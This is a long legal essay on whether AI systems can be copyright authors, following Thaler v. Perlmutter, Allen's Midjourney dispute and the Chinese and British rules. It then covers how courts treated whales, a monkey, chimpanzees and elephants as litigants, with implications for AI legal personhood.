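In his copyright case, which involved a different machine, Thaler again admitted that no human had done the creative work. On 19 May 2019 he applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He named the author as the "Creativity Machine", an AI system he had built, and listed himself only as the owner. He wrote on the application that the machine had made the artwork autonomously.

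Copyright does not normally depend on an application. An American author owns the copyright in a work as soon as it exists, and needs to register it mainly to sue people who copy it. The Artificial Inventor Project says the copyright campaign began in a single country because most countries protect creative works without registering them, so Thaler had no refusal to appeal in those countries. He has since applied in India, where his application was still pending in early 2026.

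### The argument Thaler raised too late

The Copyright Office refused the application because no human being had created the picture. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider, and each time he confirmed that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship". He argued that the requirement was unconstitutional and had no basis in the statute, and he dismissed the opinions the Office relied on as "from the Gilded Age". The main one was *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a photograph of Oscar Wilde. The company that copied the picture argued that a camera only records what is in front of it. The Court answered that the photographer had posed Wilde and arranged the scene, and it described an author as the person to whom a work "owes its origin".

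Thaler sued in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., where he argued for the first time that the picture had a human author because he had instructed and directed the machine. Judge Beryl Howell refused to consider this argument because a court reviewing an agency's decision normally relies on what the agency had before it, and Thaler had told the Copyright Office the opposite. Howell wrote in August 2023 that, on the record Thaler had "designed" from the outset, the only question was whether copyright covers a work that a computer generates autonomously. She concluded that it does not, because human authorship is "a bedrock requirement of copyright".

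On appeal, Thaler disputed in one sentence of his opening brief that he had given up the argument that making and using the machine made him the author. The appeals court said this was not enough and declined to decide whether the argument was right.

If he had won on that ground, he would have received an ordinary copyright as a human artist, and the courts would have had no reason to rule on machines. That explains why he left it out of the application. But he could have included it as a fallback, as he did in Germany and Switzerland, where only his fallback requests succeeded.

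### What the court found in the Copyright Act

The appeals court ruled against Thaler on 18 March 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Judge Patricia Millett wrote for a unanimous panel of three. Her text was harder to interpret than Judge Stark's in the patent case, because the Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author" and has no equivalent of the word "individual". She therefore looked at how the Act uses "author" in other provisions and asked whether each use makes sense for a machine.

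The Copyright Act gives the copyright to the author at the moment of creation, so the author must be able to own property. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and machines do not have lives. After an author dies, the surviving spouse, children or grandchildren can exercise the author's right to cancel earlier transfers. Anyone who transfers a copyright must sign a document. The Act protects unpublished works whatever the author's nationality or domicile, and a machine has neither. People who create a joint work must intend to merge their contributions. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that have owners and need repairs.

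The provision on unpublished works makes nationality and domicile irrelevant, so it is odd to count a machine's lack of them as evidence. The references to tools are much more persuasive because they show how Congress thought of computers when it wrote the Act.

Millett said she was not treating any one of these attributes as necessary. An author can be childless or have no fixed home. She wrote that even the ability to own property has not always mattered, because married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrighted books and counted as their authors although the law barred them from owning the copyrights. In an 1892 case, the Supreme Court recognised one such woman, a Mrs Terhune, as the author of her book.

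A few pages earlier, Millett wrote that an entity that cannot own property "cannot be an author under the statute". The two passages are hard to reconcile, and it matters which one later courts follow. If Congress let AI systems own property and sign contracts but left the Copyright Act alone, an AI system could qualify as an author if authorship depended on owning property. Millett's conclusion rules this out, because she read the Act as a whole to make "humanity a necessary condition for authorship".

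The example of married women could also help the other side in a legislature. People still acknowledged that these women had written their books, even though the law gave the copyrights to someone else. An advocate for AI systems could argue that the law should likewise acknowledge who or what made a work, and decide separately who owns it. Thaler had asked the Copyright Office to do roughly that.

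Millett also relied on history. Congress kept the word "author" when it rewrote the Act in 1976, and she inferred that it accepted the meaning the Copyright Office already gave the word. The Office's 1973 manual required a work to owe its origin to a "human agent". A commission that Congress created in 1974 to study copyright and new technology concluded that a computer is "an inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter.

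This evidence is weaker than Millett suggests. The commission published its conclusion in 1978, two years after the Act, so she cited summaries of its earlier meetings, at which no member had suggested that a computer could be an author. In 1966 the head of the Copyright Office had told Congress that "difficult questions of authorship are emerging", which suggests the question was still open. The 1973 manual is better evidence. Thaler could not rebut any of this evidence by showing that modern AI is far from inert, because Millett was using the evidence to determine what "author" meant in 1976.

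### Companies that count as authors

Thaler's best textual argument came from the rule on works made for hire. When employees create something as part of their job, the Act treats the employer as the author, and employers are often companies or governments. He argued that if a company can be an author, the word cannot be limited to human beings.

Millett replied that under the Act an employer is only "considered the author". If Congress had thought of companies as real authors, she wrote, it would have said that they "are" the author. On her reading, a human first creates the work, and the law immediately transfers authorship to the employer.

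Emory Law's *Human and Nonhuman Authorship in Thaler v. Perlmutter* calls this a "minor linguistic wrinkle", too slight to support the argument. The Act also sets a separate copyright term for corporate authors, 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever is shorter, so Congress knew how to write a term for an author with no lifespan. The criticism is fair because the full phrase, "considered the author for purposes of this title", suggests that an employer counts as an author throughout the Act, including in the provisions Millett had used to show that authors are human.

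Emory Law still supports Millett's result but offers a better explanation for it, which is that an exception for companies does not require one for machines. Congress had practical reasons for the corporate exception, since nobody could manage a film if every contributor owned part of the copyright. And until recently, every work a company claimed had been made by a human. Millett made a similar point later in the opinion, when she rejected Thaler's claim that the Creativity Machine was his employee. The Act protects only "works of authorship", so there has to be a human author before an employer has any rights to take over. The Copyright Office had rejected the same claim more simply, because Thaler and his machine had no contract.

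The rule would have a strange result under proposals to give AI systems a legal personality like that of companies. An AI system could be "considered the author" of drawings it hired a human illustrator to make, but not of anything it drew itself.

### A book from celestial beings, a garden and a monkey

Congress had not amended the Act to allow AI authors, and Millett took this as a sign that it accepted what judges had said about authorship. She cited three appeals-court decisions, none of which involved AI.

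The oldest of these rulings is *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997). The Urantia Foundation published a religious book, and Kristen Maaherra gave away copies on computer disks. Both sides believed that celestial beings had written the words, so Maaherra argued that the book had no human author and no valid copyright. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, agreed that copyright does not protect the creations of divine beings. But it upheld the Foundation's copyright because the people who received the revelations had been creative enough in choosing the questions and arranging the answers. The judges also acknowledged that copyright statutes do not expressly require a human author.

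*Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011) concerned two large ovals of wildflowers that the painter Chapman Kelley had planted in a Chicago park. Twenty years later, the park authority cut them back and changed their shape, and Kelley sued under a law that protects artists against the mutilation of their work. The Seventh Circuit held that copyright did not cover the garden, partly because nature had determined most of its form and partly because living plants keep changing. The court also wrote that authors "must be human". Millett described this as a square holding, which overstates it, because Kelley was human and nobody had claimed that the flowers were the author.

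In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), a case about photographs a monkey took of itself, the Ninth Circuit decided only that the Copyright Act does not allow animals to sue.

Millett said only that the two Ninth Circuit decisions "strongly implied" a human-authorship rule. The government was less careful when it cited the same cases against another applicant, Jason Allen. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), it told the court that federal appeals courts had "consistently refused" copyright to non-human authors, including divine spirits. That description gives no indication that the publisher of the celestial book had won. Justice Field made a bolder version of this mistake in 1889, when he cited *Santa Clara* for a point the Court had avoided. The three cases matter less here, because Millett's reading of the statute does not depend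 on them. But *Urantia* supports people who select and arrange material from a non-human source more than the government's description suggests.

### A firm rule and a question left for Congress

Millett's holding is a bright-line rule that a work qualifies for copyright only if its original author is a human being, no matter how good the work is or how capable the machine. Much of her opinion nevertheless explains why courts should leave the future of AI authorship to others.

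Thaler argued that the rule would discourage people from creating works with AI. Millett replied that people can still claim copyright in works they make with its help, and that the Creativity Machine does not respond to economic incentives. She accepted that a later machine might, and gave the example of Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, whose intelligence is comparable to a human being's. She wrote that there "will be time enough for Congress and the Copyright Office" to deal with such machines.

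The Copyright Office would still have to refuse Data if he applied tomorrow, because Millett read the Act to exclude every author who is not human. Her mention of the Office is therefore puzzling, because an agency can only advise Congress to amend a statute.

Her argument from congressional silence also has a weakness, because legislators may simply not have got round to a subject. She quoted a line about Congress acquiescing in what courts had decided from *White-Smith Music v. Apollo* (1908), in which the Supreme Court held that a player-piano roll was not a copy of the sheet music. Congress gave composers rights over mechanical reproductions of their music the following year.

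The Copyright Office had also argued that the Constitution requires human authors, because it lets Congress grant exclusive rights to "Authors and Inventors". Millett declined to decide this because the statute settled the case. This was probably her most important act of restraint. As Emory Law points out, Congress can still amend the Act to allow AI authorship, and a constitutional ruling would have prevented that. It might also have affected patents, because "Inventors" appears in the same clause. Ten months later, the government repeated the argument in its brief against Allen, telling the court that both the Act and the Constitution have long required a human author, although the appeals court it was citing had expressly left the constitutional question open.

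### The remark that machines "lack minds"

In discussing joint works, Millett wrote, "Machines lack minds and do not intend anything." This is the closest the opinion comes to a statement about moral status, since many people think an entity without a mind cannot be harmed. She cited no evidence or authority for the claim. Stark had been more cautious in the patent case, noting only that nothing in the record showed that an AI system could have beliefs.

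The remark is dictum under the ordinary test because Millett could have reached the same result without it. She said that no single attribute was essential, and she had several others to rely on. The minority of American courts that define a holding more broadly would probably not treat the remark as binding either. They require the court to have resolved an issue in the case, and whether machines have minds was not an issue because Thaler claimed that "author" covers machines whether they have minds or not.

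A later court could fairly cite the sentence in a dispute over joint authorship. If a novelist wanted to register a chatbot as co-author, the judge could say that the chatbot was incapable of the intention the Act requires, although the holding alone would be enough to exclude it.

Millett was most likely describing the machines of 2025 and how the 1976 Act treats them, so it would be a mistake to cite the sentence as a finding about AI systems in general. The court heard no expert witnesses, and courts do not normally treat one judge's description of technology as a fact that later litigants must accept. A general reading is also hard to reconcile with the passage about Data, where Millett imagined a machine as intelligent as a person.

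Lawyers will probably quote it anyway, and not only against AI systems. Later in the opinion Millett listed *mentes reae*, or guilty minds in criminal law, among the things machines do not have. A company accused of a wrong that requires intent could cite that passage to argue that its software intended nothing. Its opponent could answer that the case did not concern crime or liability.

### What the Copyright Office accepts

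Thaler asked the Supreme Court to hear the case and warned that the lower courts' decisions would have a "chilling effect" on creative uses of AI. According to Baker Donelson's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the Justice Department opposed him, arguing that his case was poorly suited to settling broader questions about AI-assisted work because he had always denied that any human contributed. The Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Australia's High Court had turned down his patent appeal because of a similar concession.

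Meanwhile the U.S. Copyright Office had been working out how to treat ordinary applicants, who do claim to have contributed something. It asked for public comments in August 2023 and received more than 10,000, from 67 countries, according to its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025). The report, published two months before Millett's ruling, recommended leaving the law as it was. The Office would register what a person had written, drawn, arranged or altered, but it concluded that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the output to make them its authors.

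The Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material by the time of the report, and a year later it reported thousands of registrations for works created using AI. Thaler's rule therefore affects few applicants directly, and most have to deal with the less certain rule on how much of the work must be their own.

### Allen and his 624 prompts

Allen used Midjourney to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. He applied to register it that September as its sole author and did not mention AI. The Copyright Office found out he had used AI because the prize had made national news.

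Allen told the examiner that he had entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney generated a grid of four images for each prompt. Allen picked one, asked for variations on it, chose one of those, then retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. He described his prompts in general terms but refused to show them to the Copyright Office. The examiner accepted that his retouching was creative and offered to register that part if he gave up any claim to the image Midjourney had generated. Allen declined. The Office rejected the application in December 2022 and twice more in 2023, and he sued in the federal trial court in Colorado in September 2024.

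Unlike Thaler, Allen says he is the author, and he reports spending more than 100 hours on the picture. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, his main argument is that AI users are treated unequally, because photographers get copyright even when luck plays a large part in the result, while the Office expects AI users to control every detail. He also relies on the prize, and IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes his court filing as saying that the picture "literally won a state art competition". The prize shows that the picture is good, which nobody disputes, but it does not show who was responsible for how it looks.

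The government compares Allen to a customer who commissions a work. It cites a case in which a woman told programmers what her company needed and another in which a builder gave a draughtsman a thumbnail sketch. Neither was an author, because they supplied ideas and someone else decided how to express them. But a man who gave a printer detailed directions for combining a set of maps could be the author, since the printer only carried them out. The government also counts the 624 attempts against Allen, arguing that someone who controlled the picture would not have needed so many.

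The comparison has a weakness, which is that the programmers and the draughtsman were people who could be authors themselves. If Midjourney takes their place, the picture has no author. The government also treats Midjourney as making its own expressive choices, while one of Millett's main points was that the Act regards machines as tools. If Midjourney is a tool, Allen can argue that whoever used it made the picture. Millett wrote that the required human author could be "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". But she added that disputes over how much the AI had contributed were "neither here nor there" in Thaler's case, so her remark about users helps Allen only as dictum.

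The government has the better case on the facts, because Allen claims copyright in the whole image and withheld the best evidence that his words determined what was in it. The comparison with photography is stronger in principle, because copyright law has never required photographers to predict every detail. But a photographer does at least choose the scene, the angle and the moment.

Both sides finished their written arguments by the end of February 2026, and McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* predicted a ruling by the autumn. The case was still undecided on 7 July, when Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) described it as one of the most closely watched in the field. The decision may be narrower than people hope. The judge must interpret the Act independently, but the government argues that he should defer to the Office on the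 facts. He could therefore hold only that the Office reached a reasonable conclusion about this picture, on a record that lacked the prompts, and leave open whether better evidence would have been enough.

### China and Britain

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat the user as the author. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man named Li was the author of a picture of a young woman he had made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Li had sued after finding the picture illustrating someone else's blog post. The court reasoned that his choice of prompts and settings, and the changes he made after seeing early results, reflected his own aesthetic judgment. It awarded him 500 yuan, about $70, and stated that the AI model could not be an author because the law recognises only people and organisations as authors.

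Other claimants have lost. A court in Zhangjiagang, near Shanghai, refused to protect Midjourney images of a children's chair shaped like a butterfly, because the designer could not produce records showing an original contribution. Under that approach, Allen might have won if he had kept his prompts and handed them over. The United States and China take the same position on machines but differ over how much a person has to do to get copyright.

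Britain has had a rule on who owns computer-generated works since 1988. When a computer generates a work without a human author, its copyright statute treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Thaler could plausibly have claimed copyright in his picture under this rule without saying anything about the machine's status. The protection lasts 50 years from the year the work was made and doesn't include a right to be named as the author.

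British courts have seldom used the rule. In 2006 David Kitchin, the judge who later wrote the Supreme Court's DABUS judgment, applied it to images shown on screen in a pool video game. He decided that the game's designer had made the necessary arrangements and that the player had contributed nothing artistic. The choice is harder with an image generator, because the company that built it and the user who typed the prompt both have some claim to have made the arrangements. The rule may also be unworkable, because British law now requires an original work to be its author's own intellectual creation, and the works it covers by definition have no human author. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the government leaned towards repealing the rule unless someone could show that it was useful.

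When Thaler applied in 2019, it was unusual to claim that a work had no human contribution, and he had an obvious reason to describe his picture that way. Such claims are more common now. An AI company might, for example, publish a mathematics paper that its model wrote, proving a new theorem. Copyright can protect the words used to explain a theorem, but not the theorem itself. If the model chose those words without a significant human contribution, anyone in the United States may reprint them. In Britain, the company could probably object under the 1988 rule.

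## Standing: animals, and then AI systems, as parties to a lawsuit

Thaler always sued in his own name, so no court had to decide whether one of his machines could be a party to a case. A party needs standing, which means an injury of its own that a court can remedy. If a party cannot sue for itself, as with a small child, the court may let someone else, called a next friend, sue on its behalf. American judges have worked out how these rules apply to non-humans in cases about whales, a monkey, chimpanzees and elephants. In March 2026 a judge in Vermont had to apply them to four characters in OpenAI's chatbot software.

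### The whales and the Navy

The US Navy built a sonar that detects quiet submarines by sending loud, low-frequency pulses hundreds of miles through the sea. A lawyer who had appointed himself to represent all the world's whales, porpoises and dolphins sued President George W. Bush over the sonar, naming the animals as the only plaintiff and calling them "the Cetacean Community". He alleged that the pulses damaged the animals' tissue and disrupted their feeding and mating. He asked the court to stop the Navy from using the sonar in wartime or periods of heightened threat until the government completed environmental reviews.

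In 1988 the Ninth Circuit wrote that an endangered Hawaiian bird called the palila "wings its way into federal court as a plaintiff in its own right". Two trial courts later relied on that sentence to hold that animals could sue under the Endangered Species Act. But in *Cetacean Community v. Bush* (2004), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel held that the sentence was nonbinding dictum and "little more than rhetorical flourishes". The Sierra Club and other human plaintiffs had been part of the palila case from the start, and a federal court can hear a case if any one plaintiff has standing, so nobody had asked whether the bird did. Even under the Ninth Circuit's broad definition of a holding, the earlier judges must have considered the issue.

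The panel then divided standing into two questions. Article III of the Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", so a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could probably remedy. Congress cannot waive that requirement. A plaintiff who meets it must also show that a statute lets that kind of plaintiff sue.

Judge William Fletcher saw no reason why Article III would prevent Congress from authorising a suit in an animal's name, since it does not prevent suits in the names of companies, trusts, ships or infants. But he held that Congress had not authorised the whales to sue. The Endangered Species Act lets "any person" sue, and its definition of "person" ends with "any other entity subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Despite this broad wording, Fletcher excluded whales because he read the Act as a scheme in which persons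 sue to protect animals, which makes animals "the protected rather than the protectors". He found no authorisation in the other environmental statutes either, and rejected an argument that the whales were an "association". From a 1993 case about a dolphin in Massachusetts, he adopted the rule that if Congress had wanted animals to sue, it "could, and should, have said so plainly".

Fletcher held that the statutes, not the Constitution, kept animals from suing, so Congress can let them sue by adding one sentence to a statute. Congress could not have overridden a constitutional bar. The same reasoning probably leaves room for a law that lets AI systems sue, since companies and ships can sue and are not alive either. But an AI system would still have to show an injury. The whales alleged physical harm. An AI system that owned property could point to lost money, while one that owned nothing would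 have to persuade a judge, without guidance from *Cetacean Community*, that altering or deleting it injures the system itself and not only its owner.

Human plaintiffs had more success against the same sonar. The Natural Resources Defense Council challenged the Navy's routine peacetime use of it, and in 2003 a federal court in California permanently restricted that use in areas rich in marine life. People could likewise sue to enforce a statute protecting AI systems, without any AI system becoming a party.

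### A monkey with standing and no right to sue

In 2011 the wildlife photographer David Slater left his camera unattended on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi, and a crested macaque took several pictures of itself. Slater published them in a book. In 2015 the animal rights organisation PETA and the researcher Antje Engelhardt sued him for copyright infringement as next friends of a macaque called Naruto, whom Engelhardt had known since his birth. Above the Law's *When a Crested Macaque Is a Necessary Party* (2018) notes that people still dispute which monkey pressed the button.

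All three judges who decided the Ninth Circuit's *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) thought Naruto should lose. The two in the majority also thought *Cetacean Community* was wrong to say that animals can satisfy Article III, but they followed it because a three-judge panel cannot overrule an earlier panel. Judge Carlos Bea, writing for the majority, urged the Ninth Circuit to re-examine *Cetacean Community*.

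Bea turned the rest of the whale decision into a simple test. Animals can sue under a federal statute if it plainly states that they can, and otherwise they cannot. The Copyright Act does not mention animals. PETA objected that the Act does not expressly authorise companies to sue either, yet they do. Bea answered that humans form and own companies, and cited Marshall's opinion in the Bank of the United States case. That answer would not work against an AI system, which humans also make and own. The plain-statement test covers only animals, but a court could easily extend it to machines.

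The main dispute was over whether PETA could sue as Naruto's next friend. A next friend must show that the party cannot sue for itself, and must have a significant relationship with it and be truly dedicated to its interests. PETA claimed no closer relationship with Naruto than with any other animal. Engelhardt could have claimed one, but she withdrew during the appeal. At the hearing, PETA's lawyer suggested that PETA could still add facts about its relationship with Naruto. The judges refused because PETA had agreed not to amend its complaint, which they believed it had done to get an earlier hearing. They also agreed that no one can be an animal's next friend unless Congress allows it.

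Bea still decided the copyright question. The whales had had no next friend at all, and he reasoned that it would be absurd to hear their case but turn Naruto away for having an inadequate one. Competent lawyers had argued Naruto's case, and he thought that was enough protection. Judge N. Randy Smith thought the court had no power to continue once PETA failed as next friend. He warned that the majority's view would let a stranger sue for any injured creature without its permission. Because a party can't bring the same claim again after a judgment, a poor representative could lose the creature's claim for good.

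Smith had the better argument about precedent. Nobody in the whale case had asked who may sue on an animal's behalf, and under the Ninth Circuit's own rule, an assumption that nobody litigated is not a holding.

He also pointed out that nobody knows whether an animal or an object wants a copyright or a bank account. AI systems pose a different difficulty, because a chatbot can readily produce a statement that it wants a bank account. But that statement depends on the chatbot's training and prompt, so whoever controls those can probably get the statement they want. A judge might find this harder to deal with than a monkey's silence, because the output would look like testimony.

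### The settlement the court refused

PETA's hearing in the Ninth Circuit went badly. Nearly two months later, PETA settled with Slater, who agreed to give a quarter of his future earnings from the pictures to charities that protect the macaques' habitat. Both sides asked the court to dismiss the appeal and erase the trial court's ruling against Naruto. The court refused on 13 April 2018, though appeals courts usually welcome settlements because they save work. It issued its judgment ten days later.

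According to Above the Law, the judges noted that under the rule on dismissal a court "may" grant such a request, that this one came late, and that they had already done much of the work. Naruto was not a party to the settlement. The judges were also wary of helping "institutional litigants" that care more about how the law develops than about the case itself, and wanted to stop the parties "manipulating precedent in a way that suits their institutional preferences". DW's *US court slams PETA in monkey selfie case* adds that the judges thought a decision in this "developing area of the law" would guide lower courts. The request to erase the trial ruling faced a separate obstacle because, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Brief of Amicus Curiae of CEI in Naruto v. Slater* argued, parties cannot normally get rid of a ruling by settling while it is on appeal.

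The court was harsher in its judgment, accusing PETA of abandoning Naruto, its supposed friend, to avoid a bad precedent, and of using him as "an unwitting pawn in its ideological goals". It also awarded Slater his legal fees for the appeal.

The timing of a settlement matters in a test case. Galanter's repeat players can settle a case that is likely to produce bad law, and the Supreme Court let the county drop *San Mateo* long after the hearing. But PETA found that a court may refuse to drop a case once it has heard argument. If PETA had accepted the trial court's decision, the only ruling against Naruto would have bound no other court. Because it appealed and settled late, the case produced a published precedent for the whole western United States.

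PETA's general counsel still welcomed the ruling, saying in *Ninth Circuit's 'Monkey Selfie' Opinion Reaffirms Nonhuman Animals' Constitutional Right* (2018) that the court had reaffirmed animals' constitutional right to bring a case when someone wrongs them. This was a fair description of the court's ruling on Article III standing. That August, a judge called for a vote on rehearing the case before a larger panel, but the Ninth Circuit voted against it, so the ruling stood. However, animals can make little use of the right until Congress passes a statute that lets them sue.

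### A writ that judges control

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation that wants courts to recognise some animals as legal persons, turned to habeas corpus because it avoided the need for a statute. Habeas corpus is an old procedure in which a court orders whoever is confining a person to justify it. In New York the legislature sets the procedure, but judges decide the scope of habeas corpus, and the legislature cannot narrow it. The law also lets someone else file the petition on the prisoner's behalf. Judges had even used habeas corpus to free enslaved people whom the law treated as property.

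The campaign chose animals that suited an argument about autonomy. Steven Wise, one of its lawyers, writes in *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood* that it began in New York in late 2013 with petitions for chimpanzees, supported by sworn statements from experts. It later filed for elephants in New York, Connecticut and Colorado. Experts could testify that both kinds of animal are self-aware, remember the past and solve problems, which would have been much harder to show for a chicken.

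In the New York cases of Tommy, a chimpanzee, and Happy, an elephant, the project also did not claim that the owners had broken any animal welfare law. Like Thaler's insistence that no human had helped DABUS, this kept the legal question simple but left no fallback. A judge who thought an animal's living conditions were bad could not order better ones without first accepting that the animal had a right to liberty.

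### No rights without duties

Tommy, a chimpanzee, lived on his owner's property in Gloversville, New York. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2014), five judges of the New York Appellate Division rejected a habeas corpus petition brought on his behalf. They found no precedent for granting habeas corpus to an animal, but accepted that this did not settle the matter because the writ is flexible. They refused because they held that rights come with duties, which a chimpanzee cannot bear.

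The judges reasoned that, under social contract theory, society gives its members rights in return for agreeing to accept responsibilities. Legal dictionaries define a person as a being capable of "rights and duties", and companies qualify because they bear legal duties. A chimpanzee cannot bear duties or be held accountable for what it does, and the judges wrote that "this incapability to bear any legal responsibilities and societal duties" made it inappropriate to give one the right to liberty.

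If the definition of a person required only the capacity for rights *or* duties, an animal that could only receive protection would qualify. The judges addressed the most obvious objection in a footnote, where they admitted that some humans are less able to bear duties than others but wrote that "collectively, human beings possess the unique ability to bear legal responsibility". They did not explain why the group's ability should count for a member who lacks it.

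The opinion lists no lawyer for Tommy's owner, so apparently no one opposed the case in court. The court took the link between rights and responsibilities mainly from two articles by the legal scholar Richard Cupp. Its ruling on one chimpanzee in a small city then became the main obstacle in every later case brought on an animal's behalf in the state.

### How later courts reused *Lavery*

The first animals *Lavery* affected were Hercules and Leo, two chimpanzees at Stony Brook University. A judge of the New York County Supreme Court, a trial court, ordered the university to justify holding them, an order Tommy's lawyers had not obtained for him. In 2015 the court found that the Nonhuman Rights Project had standing and that its earlier cases did not prevent it from suing. But the court held that *Lavery* bound it, because trial judges in New York follow an appeal ruling from another part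 of the state until their own appeal court decides the question. The project maintains that this was the only reason the court did not decide whether the detention was lawful.

That appeal court did so in 2017, when the project tried again for Tommy and for another chimpanzee, Kiko. The court repeated the argument about duties. When the project pointed out that infants and comatose adults cannot bear duties either, the court replied that they are "still human beings, members of the human community". In 2020 the same New York Appellate Division court cited its 2017 ruling when it rejected a petition for Happy in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny*. Connecticut's appeal court had meanwhile rejected the project's case for elephants there, and New York's highest court later cited that decision and both *Lavery* rulings.

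By then, several judgments supported the duties argument, but they were not independent of one another. One organisation had brought most of the cases, making much the same argument each time, and each court could cite the earlier decisions. The foreign refusals in the DABUS cases accumulated in the same way.

In 2018, New York's highest court refused to hear the appeals for Tommy and Kiko, but one of its judges had second thoughts. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Lavery*, Judge Fahey (2018) agreed with the refusal because the law discourages repeated petitions, but stressed that it was "not a decision on the merits". He then rejected the duties argument. Nobody thinks it improper to seek habeas corpus for a baby or for a parent with dementia. Philosophers distinguish a moral agent, who can choose to act rightly, from a moral patient, whom others can wrong, and a being can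 be a moral patient without being a moral agent. Fahey wrote that once the lower court had fallen back on membership of the human community, its ruling rested only on the fact that a chimpanzee is not human.

Fahey preferred to ask directly whether a chimpanzee has a right to liberty, and thought the answer depended on what chimpanzees are like. He doubted that the court should have refused to hear the first appeals in 2015. He concluded that a chimpanzee might not be a person, but "there is no doubt that it is not merely a thing". His opinion set no precedent, but it showed the project that at least one judge was willing to reopen the question. In 2021 the court agreed to hear Happy's case.

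### Happy

Happy, an Asian elephant, had lived at the Bronx Zoo for 45 years. The zoo kept her apart from its only other elephant because the two did not get on. The Nonhuman Rights Project wanted the court to send her to a sanctuary. Its experts described elephants in general but not Happy's own circumstances, while the zoo's chief veterinarian swore that moving her would cause substantial stress and endanger her health.

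The New York Court of Appeals ruled five to two against Happy, an elephant, in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022). Chief Judge Janet DiFiore's majority opinion repeated the argument linking personhood to the capacity to bear duties, but relied on it less than the court in *Lavery* had, saying only that the two are "often connected with" each other. DiFiore's main reason was that habeas corpus protects human beings "because they are humans with certain fundamental liberty rights recognized by law", regardless of their intelligence or autonomy. She also held that the writ requires release, whereas the project wanted to move Happy from one lawful confinement to another.

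The opinion relies mainly on the consequences DiFiore feared. She wrote that a ruling for Happy would have an "enormous destabilizing impact on modern society" and would threaten farming, medical research, the use of service animals and even keeping pets. She argued that courts would have no clear way to decide who could sue for the animals, which confinements were unjust or which species qualified, and asked about dolphins, dogs, cows, pigs and chickens.

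This is a serious objection, especially because many farm animals live in far tighter confinement than Happy did. But it concerns the size of the change and doesn't show that Happy has no claim. DiFiore's advice to take the matter to the legislature is also awkward, because she accepted that courts define the scope of the writ. The legislature could protect elephants in other ways, and she listed many New York statutes that already protect animals. She acknowledged that animals are sentient and that the law does not equate them with things.

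Judge Rowan Wilson's dissent begins with Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom the same zoo exhibited in its monkey house in 1906. Wilson did not equate Benga with the elephant, but used his case to show that a confinement can break no statute and still cause great suffering while doing the public little or no good. He described how courts had used habeas corpus for people with few or no legal rights. In 1772 an English court freed James Sommersett, an enslaved man held on a ship bound for Jamaica. In 1860 New York's highest court upheld the release of eight people whose owner had brought them through the state on the way to Texas. Both rulings freed the people before the court and added to public debate, though neither ended slavery. Judges had also used the writ to move children from one guardian to another, which counts against the majority's view that the writ cannot be used to order a transfer.

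Wilson answered that "the holder of a right need not have a duty at all", because a right exists when someone else has a duty. Federal law forbids people to capture bald eagles, so eagles have a right against capture even though they have no duties in return. He quoted *Cetacean Community*, which states that animals have many legal rights. The majority had listed the same case among decisions meant to show that courts could not give animals the rights and responsibilities of legal persons. Wilson's use of the case is closer to Fletcher's opinion.

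Wilson wanted courts to weigh the animal's interest in freedom against the value that the zoo and society get from confining it. The majority called this a "subjective" standard that would lead to confusion case by case. That criticism was fair, since he gave little guidance on the standard's limits. Judge Jenny Rivera also dissented. The majority described her as basing liberty rights on autonomy and objected that she left the term undefined. They called both dissenters' comparison of Happy's case with those of enslaved people and abused women and children "odious".

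In January 2025 the project lost again in the Colorado Supreme Court, in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Cheyenne Mountain Zoological Society*, a case about five elderly African elephants. All six participating justices joined the opinion. According to Nonprofit Issues' *Animals Lose Again, Denied Standing to Sue for Rights*, the court thought that including animals in the word "person" would be a "monumental change in the law", which it would expect the legislature to make explicitly. That is close to the Ninth Circuit's test for federal statutes. Duane Morris' *Colorado Supreme Court Concludes (Unsurprisingly) That Elephants Aren't Persons* quotes the justices as observing that courts had denied all of the project's habeas petitions "for the same or very similar reasons".

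### The duties argument applied to a machine and a whale

Suppose an AI system buys advertising for small businesses, reliably does what its contracts require, and feels nothing. On *Lavery*'s reasoning, it is a better candidate for rights than Tommy was, because it can follow a rule, keep a promise and give an account of what it did.

Today, an AI system that can carry out a contract would still fail the test of whether it can bear legal duties. It cannot be held legally accountable for the contract, because it owns nothing and so cannot pay damages for breaking it. A legislature could change this by letting the system own property, as legislatures have done for companies. Passing the test therefore depends on what the law grants as well as on a being's own abilities. No change in the law could enable a chimpanzee to bear duties unless a human managed its property and answered for it.

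Showing that an AI system can bear duties might not achieve much either. The court in *Lavery* treated the inability to bear duties as a reason to refuse rights, but did not hold that everything able to bear duties has rights. American courts before the Civil War held slaves accountable for crimes while denying them most rights. A company bears duties, yet it cannot use habeas corpus, because nobody can hold it in custody. Even if a court could make sense of confining the advertising system, it would be hard to say what the system lost by being confined.

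Unlike the machine, a whale cannot make a contract or pay a fine, but sonar can injure it. If only those who can bear duties can have rights, the law could deny the whale a right to liberty that would matter to it, while granting the machine one that would be worthless to it.

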